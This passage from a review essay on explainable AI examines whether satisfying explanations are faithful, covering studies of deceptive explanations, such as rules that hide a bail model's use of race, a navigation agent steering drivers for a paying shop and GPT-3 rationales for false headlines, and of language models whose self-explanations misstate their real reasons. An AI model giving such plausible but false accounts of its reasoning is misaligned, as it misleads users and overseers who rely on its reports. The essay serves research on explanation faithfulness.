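In the test, people with informative explanations made significantly smaller errors than people with placebic ones, by about half a year per choice (p = .0025). But people with informative explanations did not do significantly better than people with no explanation (p = .0733). The placebic explanations did not help, and an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen limit, showed that the placebic group and the group without explanations were within half a year of each other.

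Participants also earned a bonus for accuracy, and by this measure the informative explanations beat no explanation (p = .0362) as well as the placebic ones (p = .0075). The bonus and the average error can give different results because the bonus for a choice fell by a quarter for each year of error and reached zero at four years. For example, someone who is exactly right once and six years out once earns half the maximum, while someone who is three years out both times earns a quarter, although both have an average error of three years. The informative explanations probably helped people more than no explanation did, but the evidence for this is weaker than the comparison with the placebic group suggests.

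#### Equally satisfied with the agent

After the test, the two groups that had received explanations rated the agent on a seven-point scale. Their satisfaction was practically the same (p = .843 for a difference), and an equivalence test indicated that the gap was less than half a point (p = .048). Shymanski and colleagues conclude that researchers can't distinguish useful explanations from useless ones by satisfaction ratings alone.

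This result is less striking than it sounds because of how satisfaction was measured. The satisfaction score averaged the answers to three questions, only one of which mentioned the explanations. The other two asked whether participants had enjoyed the agent and enjoyed collaborating with it, which better pension advice would not obviously affect. Three separate questions asked whether the explanations had helped participants understand the cases and solve later ones. Those ratings were higher for the informative explanations, but the researchers could establish neither a difference (p = .091) nor equivalence (p = .416).

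Another result counts against the idea that people prefer any explanation to none. When all three groups rated how well the practice section had prepared them, the placebic group was not significantly more satisfied than the group that had received no explanations (p = .6074). The researchers had expected the placebic group to be happier with the agent's presence.

Satisfaction was also a poor guide to how well an individual had done. The table below shows the correlations between satisfaction and test error, with the sign reversed so that a higher number means more satisfied people did better. The last column gives the chance, calculated as for the heatmaps, that the more satisfied of two randomly chosen people did better.

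| Rating | Correlation with accuracy | Higher rating identifies the better performer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with practice | .391 | 63% |
| Explanatory power | .321 | 60% |
| Satisfaction with the agent | .068 | 52% |

Even the first two correlations may partly reflect hindsight, because participants saw their errors and bonuses during the test and gave their ratings afterwards. People who had just lost money may have blamed the practice section, much as success may have raised people's ratings of the military scout.

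The study tests whether explanations are informative more than whether they accurately describe how the system reached its answer. "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later" is a rule about pensions, and it would be just as useful if the calculator had reached its answer in some other way or if a human adviser had said it. The placebic explanations were true but taught people nothing, so we can't infer from equal satisfaction with the two kinds how people would react to a false account of a system.

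### Invented reasons for picking a song

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, used false explanations of an AI system. They call an explanation "bogus" if it is plausible but has no connection with how the AI reached its answer. Eighty people listened to clips of old Eurovision songs, read the lyrics and guessed whether each song had come first or last. They then saw the predictions of an AI that had supposedly learned from artist names, countries and lyrics. The AI did not exist, and the researchers generated its predictions from each participant's own answers so that exactly half were right.

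Half the participants saw a bogus explanation with each prediction. The researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and had it write the reasoning. In one explanation, ChatGPT interpreted a line from an Austrian song as a sign of determination and perseverance, and praised the singer's "emotive delivery".

These explanations did not persuade people. When the AI disagreed with them, participants in both groups switched to its answer only 8 per cent of the time on average. Seven people with bogus explanations switched at least once, compared with ten without them. The group with explanations also thought the AI less likely to predict the next Eurovision winner, yet reported slightly more trust in a questionnaire, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. None of these differences was statistically significant,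 and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, so the results are weak evidence of a conflict between what people said and what they did.

People's resistance may have had little to do with spotting the falsehood. They had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. The group with explanations had also been better at the task from the start, with 70 per cent correct against 63, which gave them more reason to stick to their choices. Of the 23 people who commented on the explanations, only two called them implausible. Nobody remarked that the AI, which supposedly had no access to the music, could not have heard the singer's delivery. One participant did notice that individually plausible explanations contradicted each other.

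### A respectable explanation for an unfair model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built false explanations to appeal to a particular audience. They started with a model that classed defendants as risky or not risky for bail decisions. The model openly used race and gender; one rule, for example, classed African American men who did not pay rent as risky. They then generated an explanation of the model that left out race and gender but cited factors people expect a bail decision to depend on, such as earlier time in jail or a failure to appear in court.

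The explanation is itself a list of if-then rules that gives a verdict on each defendant. The researchers measure its quality by comparing its verdicts with the model's:

Fidelity = 1 − share of defendants on whom the explanation and the model disagree

This measure is common in machine learning, but it only compares the explanation's answers with the model's, so it doesn't measure causal fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can score a perfect 1 and still give entirely the wrong cause. In their proof, two features always have the same value. The model uses the forbidden feature and the explanation uses the acceptable one, so their answers always match. Suppose all the members of one ethnic group lived in one district and nobody else did. A rule about the district would then match a rule about ethnicity for every defendant. The two rules would give different answers only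 if someone changed a defendant's ethnicity in the input and left the address alone, which is the kind of intervention that tests causal fidelity.

Real features rarely match so neatly, so a second proof covers imperfect matches:

Error of the acceptable explanation ≤ L + 2R + A

L is the error of the best explanation that may use any feature. R is the disagreement between the unfair model and the best substitute model that avoids race and gender. A is the extra error from explaining that substitute with rules that also avoid those features. R counts twice because the proof involves switching from the unfair model to the substitute and back. With invented values of 4 per cent for L, 3 per cent for R and 1 per cent for A, the explanation's error is at most 4 + 6 + 1 = 11 per cent, so it would agree with the unfair model on at least 89 per cent of defendants without mentioning race.

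To find such rules, Lakkaraju and Bastani adapted an existing program that searches for simple rules that agree with a model. They removed rules that contained forbidden features and rewarded the program for including desired features. In a study with 47 law students, participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model if they saw the misleading explanation than if they saw the model's actual rules.

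This is the first of these experiments in which people clearly responded better to an unfaithful account than to a faithful one. The unfaithful account was false about the system itself, and both accounts were lists of rules, so the difference in trust can't be due to one being in words and the other in numbers. But the students were judging whether to trust the model, not how good they found the explanation. The actual rules let them see that the bail model used race, and they were right to reject it for that. They couldn't tell from their legal knowledge whether an explanation was true of the model, just as the doctors couldn't tell from their expertise with X-rays. A developer who chose the account that produced more trust would pick the one that hid the model's use of race.

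### Directions that serve someone else

A company may also have a financial motive to mislead. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) imagine a shopkeeper who pays to have a navigation system send drivers past the shop. They argue that research on what people like in an explanation also shows how to deceive them. They designed four explainers to exploit that research.

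Fifty participants chose a route on maps that showed each route's travel time. An AI agent then recommended a route, usually a longer one, and they chose again. At the end, they decided which of the four agents, if any, to install in their car.

| Agent | What it offered | Persuaded people to change route | Chosen for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | A long, general text about traffic signals, topography and the like | Over 43% of the time | 40% |
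| Contrastive | A comparison with slower routes only | Over 43% | 38% |
| Statistical | General formulas for distance and speed | 15% | 6% |
| Sociable | Flattery about the user's "discerning taste" | 18% | 4% |

The remaining 12 per cent did not want any of the agents. Masters and colleagues stress that 88 per cent of participants changed their minds at least once. But even the two most persuasive agents failed more than half the time, and people mostly ignored the formulas and the flattery.

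The agents were deceptive partly about the world, because they presented a route as better when it usually wasn't, and partly about the system, because they hid whose interests the recommendation served. Everything in the exhaustive agent's text was true, but it obscured the lack of any good reason to take the route. Participants could have detected the deception by both kinds of agent by reading the times on the map.

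The researchers also tried an agent that recommended a bad route with no explicit explanation, only a table listing the routes in order of speed. It changed people's minds 10.7 per cent of the time. This was the closest thing in the study to a recommendation on its own, so the two successful styles of explanation seem to have roughly quadrupled the effect of bad advice.

The last column is the most relevant to satisfaction. Almost four in five participants wanted to install one of the two agents that had misled people most. This shows that people can like an explainer that works against them, but not that they prefer it to an honest one, because none of the agents gave an honest recommendation with a clear reason.

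### False reasons for believing the news

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, compared honest explanations with deceptive ones that made false claims about the world. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labelled each headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. For some participants, the label came with a reason. The researchers produced these reasons by having GPT-3, an early language model, complete "This is true because" or "This is false because", as needed, and selecting the better results.

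A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 points (p = 0.009) and 0.72 points (p = 0.0001), respectively. These results are strong evidence that giving false reasons for a claim can persuade people more than the claim alone.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not preregistered this comparison, and suggest that deceptive explanations may benefit from novelty and emotional content, as fake news does. A simpler possibility is that people's first ratings tended to be right, which gave deceptive explanations more room to change them even if they were no more convincing. Someone who has given a true headline a 4, for example,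 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one.

When a deceptive explanation for a false headline did not logically support its conclusion, people's belief in the headline was 0.35 points lower than when it did (p = 0.02). For true headlines, faulty logic made no significant difference (p = 0.13). People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no less likely to be misled, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation.

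Readers can at least check this sort of falsehood by looking up whether a headline is true and judging whether the argument is coherent. Those checks would not expose the bail model's misleading explanation, which was coherent and mostly gave the right verdicts. GPT-3's explanations were claims about events in the news, and Danry and colleagues did not compare them with whatever had produced the label. GPT-3 could as easily have completed the sentence "I labelled this false because", and readers could not have looked up whether the reason it gave was the real one.

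## Language models that explain their own answers

People usually get a language model to explain itself by asking it either to justify an answer it has already given, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation, or to write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called a chain of thought.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that language models learn to explain by imitating people who explain human decisions. But a language model produces both the answer and the explanation, unlike the network that wrote the Frogger rationales, so it might have some information about its reasons that an outsider lacks.

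### How approval could favour convincing reasons

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, after calculating how likely every possible continuation is given the text so far. When someone asks why it gave an answer, it repeats this procedure with its own answer now part of the text. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the model therefore has no access to the process behind its answer, so its explanation is unlikely to be real introspection. This argument is based on the model's design rather than on measurement, and it isn't conclusive, because a model can reuse some of the internal states it computed while answering.

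Developers usually train the model further on human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices. In the usual version, it gives each response a score r and estimates the chance that raters prefer response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

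If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the estimated chance that a rater prefers A is 73 per cent. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The formula doesn't include what caused an answer. The scores are fitted only to the raters' choices, and raters see only the text.

Suppose a model gives an essay a low mark for being short. The explanation it generates could be that the essay is short or that the argument lacks evidence. If raters prefer the second explanation, training on their ratings will make such explanations more common, but the model may still mark by length.

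Researchers have measured whether raters' approval correlates with faithfulness, but it is only an inference that preference training makes explanations less faithful. The little direct evidence points the other way. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, compared versions of Olmo 3 from different points in its training and found signs that faithfulness rises during post-training. Developers usually apply preference training at this stage, but they also use other methods, so the result can't show what preference training contributed. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, cite a 2025 study by McMillan and colleagues in which RLHF improved faithfulness in some settings.

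### Whether plausible explanations are better guides

GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. Anyone who read this would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, GPT-4 said it isn't. The explanation is reasonable as a description of Morocco, but it misleads readers about how GPT-4 answers a closely related question.

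Chen and colleagues turned this kind of mismatch into a test. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer questions and explain the answers, then had language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. People worked out what the explanation implied the model would answer. The researchers dropped the questions for which it implied nothing, and compared the rest with the model's real answers:

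Precision = inferences that match the model's answer ÷ all questions for which the explanation implies an answer

On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was between 77 and 84 per cent. Although a model writes a chain of thought before it answers, these explanations were no more precise than post-hoc ones. To check that the test could detect bad explanations, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent.

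A precision of about 80 per cent is hard to interpret because no group made predictions without an explanation. The reader who ignored the robot's rationale did better on the boulder maps than the one who believed it.

The more important result concerns ratings. People judged how plausible four explanations of the same answer were, based on whether they were factually correct and coherent. The correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012, while the raters' correlation with one another was 0.388. Suppose a developer keeps the most plausible of every four explanations. If both measures followed a bell curve, that explanation would on average be 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for plausibility. Its expected advantage in precision would be:

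1.03 × 0.012 ≈ 0.012 standard deviations

Choosing at random would do practically as well.

Chen and colleagues argue that noise can't account for such a weak correlation, but the agreement figure they cite is for plausibility only. Each explanation's precision is estimated from about six usable questions, which gives a typical error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 6), or 16 percentage points. GPT-4's explanations were on average only 5.5 points more precise than GPT-3.5's. Noise this large could hide a modest correlation. The study is good evidence that plausibility is a poor guide to precision, but weaker evidence that the two are unrelated. Its conclusion about RLHF is an extrapolation, because the researchers did not train a model on anyone's ratings.

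### The case that self-explanations help

Mayne and colleagues added the missing comparison, between predictions made with and without a model's explanation. They took cases from real datasets, including patients who might have heart disease, employees who might leave their company and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. One model judged a case and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then saw another real case that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age and cholesterol. It predicted the first model's answer to this new case, once without the explanation and once with it.

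The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the normalised gain is 9 ÷ 30, or 30 per cent.

Explanations improved predictors' accuracy for all 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gains were 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes.

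The gain varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8 per cent for diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for the moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong.

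#### Explanations from another model

A plausible explanation might help a predictor even if it doesn't come from the model that gave the answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model that belonged to a different family but had given the same answer. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows how much of the benefit remained.

| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation | Benefit that remained |
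|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Self-explanations were better in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage may come from the models having seen their own written reasoning, but the Gemma models, which do not reason in writing before they answer, also had an advantage.

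The table also shows that explanations from another model gave around nine tenths of the benefit. These explanations are rationalisations, like those of the robots. They probably work because models trained on similar text give weight to similar symptoms, so the plausible reason is often the real one. A model with an unusual reason, like the robot with a leftover bonus, would be harder for another model to explain.

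### Doubts about the tests

Five months after Mayne and colleagues published their positive case, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit language models. They mainly criticise tests that alter the input. They mention simulatability but set it aside, so they are not replying directly to Mayne and colleagues, but several of their objections apply to simulatability tests too.

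One objection is that a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a changed answer may be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to estimate the effect of this randomness. A predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were 35.6 and 34.9 per cent. Randomness explains about a third of the shortfall from 100 per cent for Qwen and a seventh for Gemma.

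Trivial changes to the text, such as removing a comma, can also change a language model's answer, so an experimenter may wrongly attribute a different answer to a change in content. Mayne and colleagues reduced this problem by describing every case with a fixed template, but changing a patient's age still changes the text as well as the age.

The strongest objection is that artificial inputs may confuse the model. If researchers delete every word that expresses a feeling from a film review, the model may still label it positive or negative, or it may refuse to answer because the remaining text looks odd. Real cases avoid this problem, but unlike artificial ones, they can't separate two features that always go together, like ethnicity and district in the bail example. An explanation that cites the wrong feature will then help the predictor just as much as one that cites the right feature.

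These objections reflect a disagreement about what makes an explanation faithful. Mayne and colleagues say that it should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues want it to reflect the process behind the decision. An explanation can help with prediction without reflecting that process, and the borrowed explanations very likely did so in some cases. Mayne and colleagues show that self-explanations contain useful information on average. Their results can't establish that a particular explanation gives the real cause, and they accept that an average may not be enough where safety is critical.

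The sceptics say that it is unsafe to act on an unfaithful explanation, but if no test of faithfulness is reliable, people can't tell which explanations are safe to act on. The sceptics suggest adding verification steps and treating self-explanations as arguments for people to weigh, rather than as reports of what happened inside the model, but they offer no new data on whether this works.

#### Asking for a reason first

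In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to classify a text and then show what their answer depended on by making the smallest edit that would change the answer. For example, a model that calls a film review negative might replace "dull" with "gripping". The researchers then gave the edited text back to the model. If its answer did not change, the model had failed to identify what the answer depended on.

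Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as relevant, so fidelity and agreement with people improved together in these comparisons.

When the researchers instructed a model to name the main reasons for its answer first, its edits were smaller and overlapped more with the passages people had marked, but they changed its answer less often. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that asking for reasons led the models to edit what looked like evidence rather than what had driven their decision. Nobody rated these explanations, so the study measures resemblance to human reasons, not satisfaction. Still, a designer who chose between the instructions by that resemblance would have picked the less faithful method.

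### What human readers get from the explanations

The predictors in the positive case were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave a similar task to 28 people. Participants saw a question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without an explanation and then with one.

With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could be chance. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the same question twice, but the increase in confidence was far out of proportion to the increase in accuracy.

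Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. One participant read that some American programmes offer free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils, and inferred that GPT-4 would say few pupils are guaranteed lunch. Details that sounded relevant misled other participants. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

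Language models gained much more from the same kind of help, about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. Part of the gain may come from a greater willingness to guess, since the models could decline to make a prediction. Their predictions matched those of the human participants only about 60 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but that was on the narrower task of deciding what an explanation implies. It is therefore uncertain how much of the benefit in the positive case would carry over to human readers.

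Two smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that explanations can raise confidence without improving judgement. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used language models in place of readers and gave them written explanations of an energy forecast. The text raised their confidence but did not improve their accuracy on any of five tasks, and its presence seemed to matter more than its content. In a master's thesis, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (Aziz, 2026), eight people rated explanations of hate-speech labels. Their ratings of faithfulness barely correlated with the thesis's measure of it (below 0.03), but that measure was agreement with words that human annotators had marked, which is closer to plausibility than to causal fidelity.

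### Reasoning that helps a model and reasoning people can follow

Some models write long chains of thought, called reasoning traces, before they answer. Developers also use these traces to train smaller models. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether the traces that work best for training are also the ones people find clearest.

The task was to answer questions about a person's career from a list of facts, such as who else employed him while he was at a certain university. The researchers trained four small models on traces from DeepSeek R1, on GPT-4o-mini's summaries or explanations of those traces, or on short traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts. They also asked 100 people to rate these texts, in four groups of 25 that each saw only one kind. The ratings below, out of 5, come from a shorter paper on the same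 experiment, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati's *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025).

| Text | Could follow each step | Consistent with the facts given | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 trace | 3.46 | 3.34 | 4.65 |
| Summary of R1 trace | 4.54 | 4.24 | 2.87 |
| Explanation of R1 trace | 4.28 | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Program's trace | 4.84 | 4.84 | 2.31 |

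Training on R1's traces produced the most accurate model in three cases out of four, but people found those traces the hardest to follow. The program's traces had the best ratings but were less useful for training than R1's traces, the summaries or the explanations. When readers rated whether the text helped them understand the conclusion, the test statistic implies that a random reader of an R1 trace would give a higher rating than a random reader of a program's trace only about 26 per cent of the time (161 ÷ 625, with ties counted as half).

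This result is about clarity rather than causal fidelity. The questions on faithfulness covered whether the reasoning had gaps and fitted the facts provided, not whether it had produced the answer, so the study doesn't show that people prefer false accounts of a model. It does show that a developer who edits traces until people like them may make them less useful for training.

In a part of the research more relevant to fidelity, Bhambri and colleagues trained two models on examples in which the trace cited the wrong fact but the answer was right. This did not consistently reduce accuracy. In one case, the trace from a small Llama model gave the relevant fact as a man's employment at Royal Air Force College Cranwell in February 1959, but the answer correctly named his employer as the History Museum of Armenia. The trace looks like the reason for the answer, but the model is very unlikely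 to have reached the answer that way.

The researchers recommend using traces to improve the model and giving users separate explanations, which would be easier to read. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries people liked, and a different model had solved the problem, so someone would still have to check such explanations against the model they describe.

### Rewarding the real reason

Preference training can use a measure of fidelity, instead of human preferences, to select the preferred explanation. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*. They estimated how strongly each word in a question had influenced the model's answer, and how strongly it had influenced the explanation. If the two rankings of words were similar, they counted the explanation as consistent with the answer.

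For each question, the researchers had the model write five explanations, then trained it to prefer the most consistent one to the least consistent. In one example, the model answered "windy" to a question about sailing. Its most consistent explanation drew on the word "sails" and said that wind fills them, while its least consistent one drew on "calm seas". After training, the explanations were more consistent and the answers were as accurate as before.

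The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but not to a different way of estimating each word's influence. A model can therefore become more faithful by one measure but not by another. An explanation can also depend on the word "sails" without giving it as a reason.

During training, Cheah and colleagues rewarded models for explanations that mentioned an inserted word if it had changed the answer and left it out otherwise. Suppose a model reads that Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and says that he does so to be helpful. The researchers insert the word "secretly", and the model now says that he wants to take the credit. Since nothing else has changed, "secretly" must have made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

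The researchers scored the models by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. To see what such a score means, imagine 100 insertions, 50 of which change the answer. The model mentions 42 of those 50, and 9 of the 50 that change nothing:

Correlation = (42 × 41 − 9 × 8) ÷ √(51 × 49 × 50 × 50) ≈ 0.66

Explanations that mentioned every insertion, or none, would earn no credit. The study's two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, started with scores close to zero and reached scores as high as 0.664, and up to 0.691 on kinds of questions they had not trained on. The researchers found no sign that the models were earning the reward by shortening their explanations or copying the question.

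The researchers had earlier trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this about equally well, with correlations above 0.66, but still failed to mention the influential words in their explanations. At least in these models, an unfaithful explanation did not always mean that the model lacked the information.

Training on inserted words did little to improve explanations of another influence, phrases that hint at what the user believes. Only Llama showed any transfer, and only from inserted words to hints. A developer would probably have to train separately for each kind of influence, including some not yet identified.

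The main results of both training studies are automatic scores, which don't measure whether people would like the new explanations less. That may depend on what caused the model's answer. A reader might find the account of Jordan's motives more convincing if it mentions "secretly", but would probably be less pleased to read that the model chose an answer because the user seemed to want it.

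## What satisfaction questionnaires measure

Researchers often write their own satisfaction questions for each study, which makes results hard to compare. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. The paper defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system.

Users rate the scale's eight statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Four are about the explanation itself: that it makes the user understand how the tool works, is satisfying, has sufficient detail and seems complete. The other four are about its uses: that it tells the user how to use the tool, is useful to their goals, shows how accurate the tool is and lets them judge when to trust it. None of the eight statements is about whether the explanation is true.

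Hoffman and colleagues intend the scale for people who have already worked with a system and received its explanations. They offer a separate checklist with similar content for researchers who want to judge explanations independently. They hypothesise that satisfying explanations help users form a good mental model, meaning an accurate picture of the system, and that this leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They recommend measuring mental models, trust and performance separately, so they did not propose satisfaction as a replacement for a test of understanding. The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), drops the statement about when to trust the tool, leaving seven, and adds a warning that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is "piecemeal or flawed".

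### Which statements belong in the questionnaire

A questionnaire is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Content validity means that the questions cover the right subject matter, so a driving theory test without road signs would lack it. Construct validity means that the scores behave as the theory behind the questionnaire predicts. For example, if satisfaction and trust are different things, their scores should not be interchangeable. Criterion validity means that the scores agree with an independent measure of something that matters. A driving test would have it if people who did well in the test had fewer accidents.

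Hoffman and colleagues mainly examined content validity. At a meeting of XAI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, 35 people labelled each of nine draft statements as essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The method comes from Lawshe, who proposed the content validity ratio in 1975:

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) ÷ (N/2)

N is the number of raters and nₑ the number who call the statement essential. The ratio is 1 if everyone does, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does. Suppose 20 of 35 raters call a statement essential, 10 call it useful and 5 call it unnecessary. The ratio is (20 − 17.5) ÷ 17.5 = 0.14, which is weak support. Hoffman and colleagues counted "useful" together with "essential", so the same answers would give them (30 − 17.5) ÷ 17.5 = 0.71.

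Even with this more generous count, the average ratios for different groups of raters ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, so 72 to 80 per cent of the labels were "essential" or "useful". Hoffman and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 0.50. The raters with doctorates averaged only 0.43, but the researchers considered the agreement reasonably high for a group of this size. They dropped one statement, that the explanation contains irrelevant details, because many raters found it confusing. It was the only statement for which agreement lowered the explanation's score, so someone who agrees with everything now gives the highest possible score.

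The raters were mostly people who build or study explanations. Their answers show that the statements fit the field's idea of satisfaction reasonably well, but they don't show what users who agree with the statements have understood.

Hoffman and colleagues also tested whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of technology such as cruise control and hurricane forecasting. Experts had written the good explanations, and Hoffman's team had written the bad ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some incorrect statements. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that narrowly missed significance (p < .08). But the scale's eight statements, worth up to five points each, total at most 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version. The published test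 statistic of 0.455 also doesn't fit the p-value, although 4.55 would.

A larger test of the same kind would still not show whether readers notice falsehoods, because the bad explanations had several faults at once and the volunteers may have rated them lower only for being short.

### Consistent answers and true ones

Questionnaire studies usually report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different questions go together. If the answers to every question vary about equally, it is roughly:

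α = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between them. Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86, which is usually considered good. Alpha increases with the number of questions, so eight questions with an average correlation of only 0.43 would produce this value. Two questions with the same correlation would have an alpha of 0.60. Hoffman and colleagues give the average correlation as 0.71, but that would imply an alpha of about 0.95, so one of their figures is probably wrong. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), which later used the scale, reports an alpha of 0.746.

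A high alpha shows that the questions measure something consistently, but it doesn't show what they measure. Suppose a hundred people read that the boulder robot moved right to avoid a boulder. Half believe it and agree with all eight statements, while the other half find the robot irritating and disagree with all eight. Alpha would be 1, although nobody knows about the forgotten bonus that actually made the robot move right.

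Questionnaires can also be internally consistent but measure the same thing as one another. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a study in which 166 online shoppers compared two explanations of an AI's verdict on whether a product review was fake. One was a text by ChatGPT, and the other was a set of highlighted words from a different classifier. Participants answered two or three questions about which explanation was better on each of six qualities. The questions for each quality were consistent with one another, with alphas from .71 to .88. But the estimated correlation between satisfaction and understandability was .99, and between satisfaction and trust .95. Researchers usually want such figures below .85 or .90. Only mental effort was clearly distinct from the other qualities.

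The researchers attribute this to a halo effect, in which people form one overall opinion and repeat it whatever the question. The format probably strengthened the effect, since every question was a choice between the same two explanations, and anyone with a clear favourite could keep choosing it. Separate ratings might overlap less, but a study that reports gains in satisfaction, trust and understandability may still have counted one gain three times.

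One of the understandability questions was whether the explanation made the AI's decision-making process more transparent. Participants strongly preferred ChatGPT's text for understandability overall, by 1.31 on a scale from −2 to 2. The researchers based their instructions to ChatGPT on interviews about how shoppers spot fake reviews, and did not aim to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. Producing explanations this way is a rationalising policy. The text may sometimes have named the real cause, but nobody tested this, and participants had no way to find out.

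### What satisfied people have in common

Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, studied which opinions about an explanation go with high satisfaction. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. In one of their examples, a woman with a high-school education would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary.

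They analysed the answers of 196 people who had each rated 30 such explanations, mostly on scales from 1 to 6. Besides satisfaction, the ratings covered feasibility (whether a person could realistically make the change), trust (whether the change would bring about the result) and five other qualities. A regression estimated how much each of them contributed:

Satisfaction ≈ 0.18 + 0.36 × feasibility + 0.36 × trust + 0.17 × completeness + smaller terms

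If someone rates an explanation three points higher on both feasibility and trust, their predicted satisfaction rises by about 2.2 points. Three more points for completeness add only about 0.5. With the other ratings held constant, fairness made no significant difference. Understandability had a slightly negative effect, but that rating was mainly a check on whether people could follow the English.

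Together, the seven ratings accounted for about 76 per cent of the variation in satisfaction, but each participant gave both the ratings and the satisfaction score for the same explanation. Feasibility, trust, consistency, completeness and fairness also tended to rise and fall together, and Domnich and colleagues suggest that people were largely forming a single impression of quality. Without feasibility and trust, the other five ratings still accounted for 58 per cent. The analysis predicts one opinion from other opinions, so it can't show which properties of an explanation led to those opinions.

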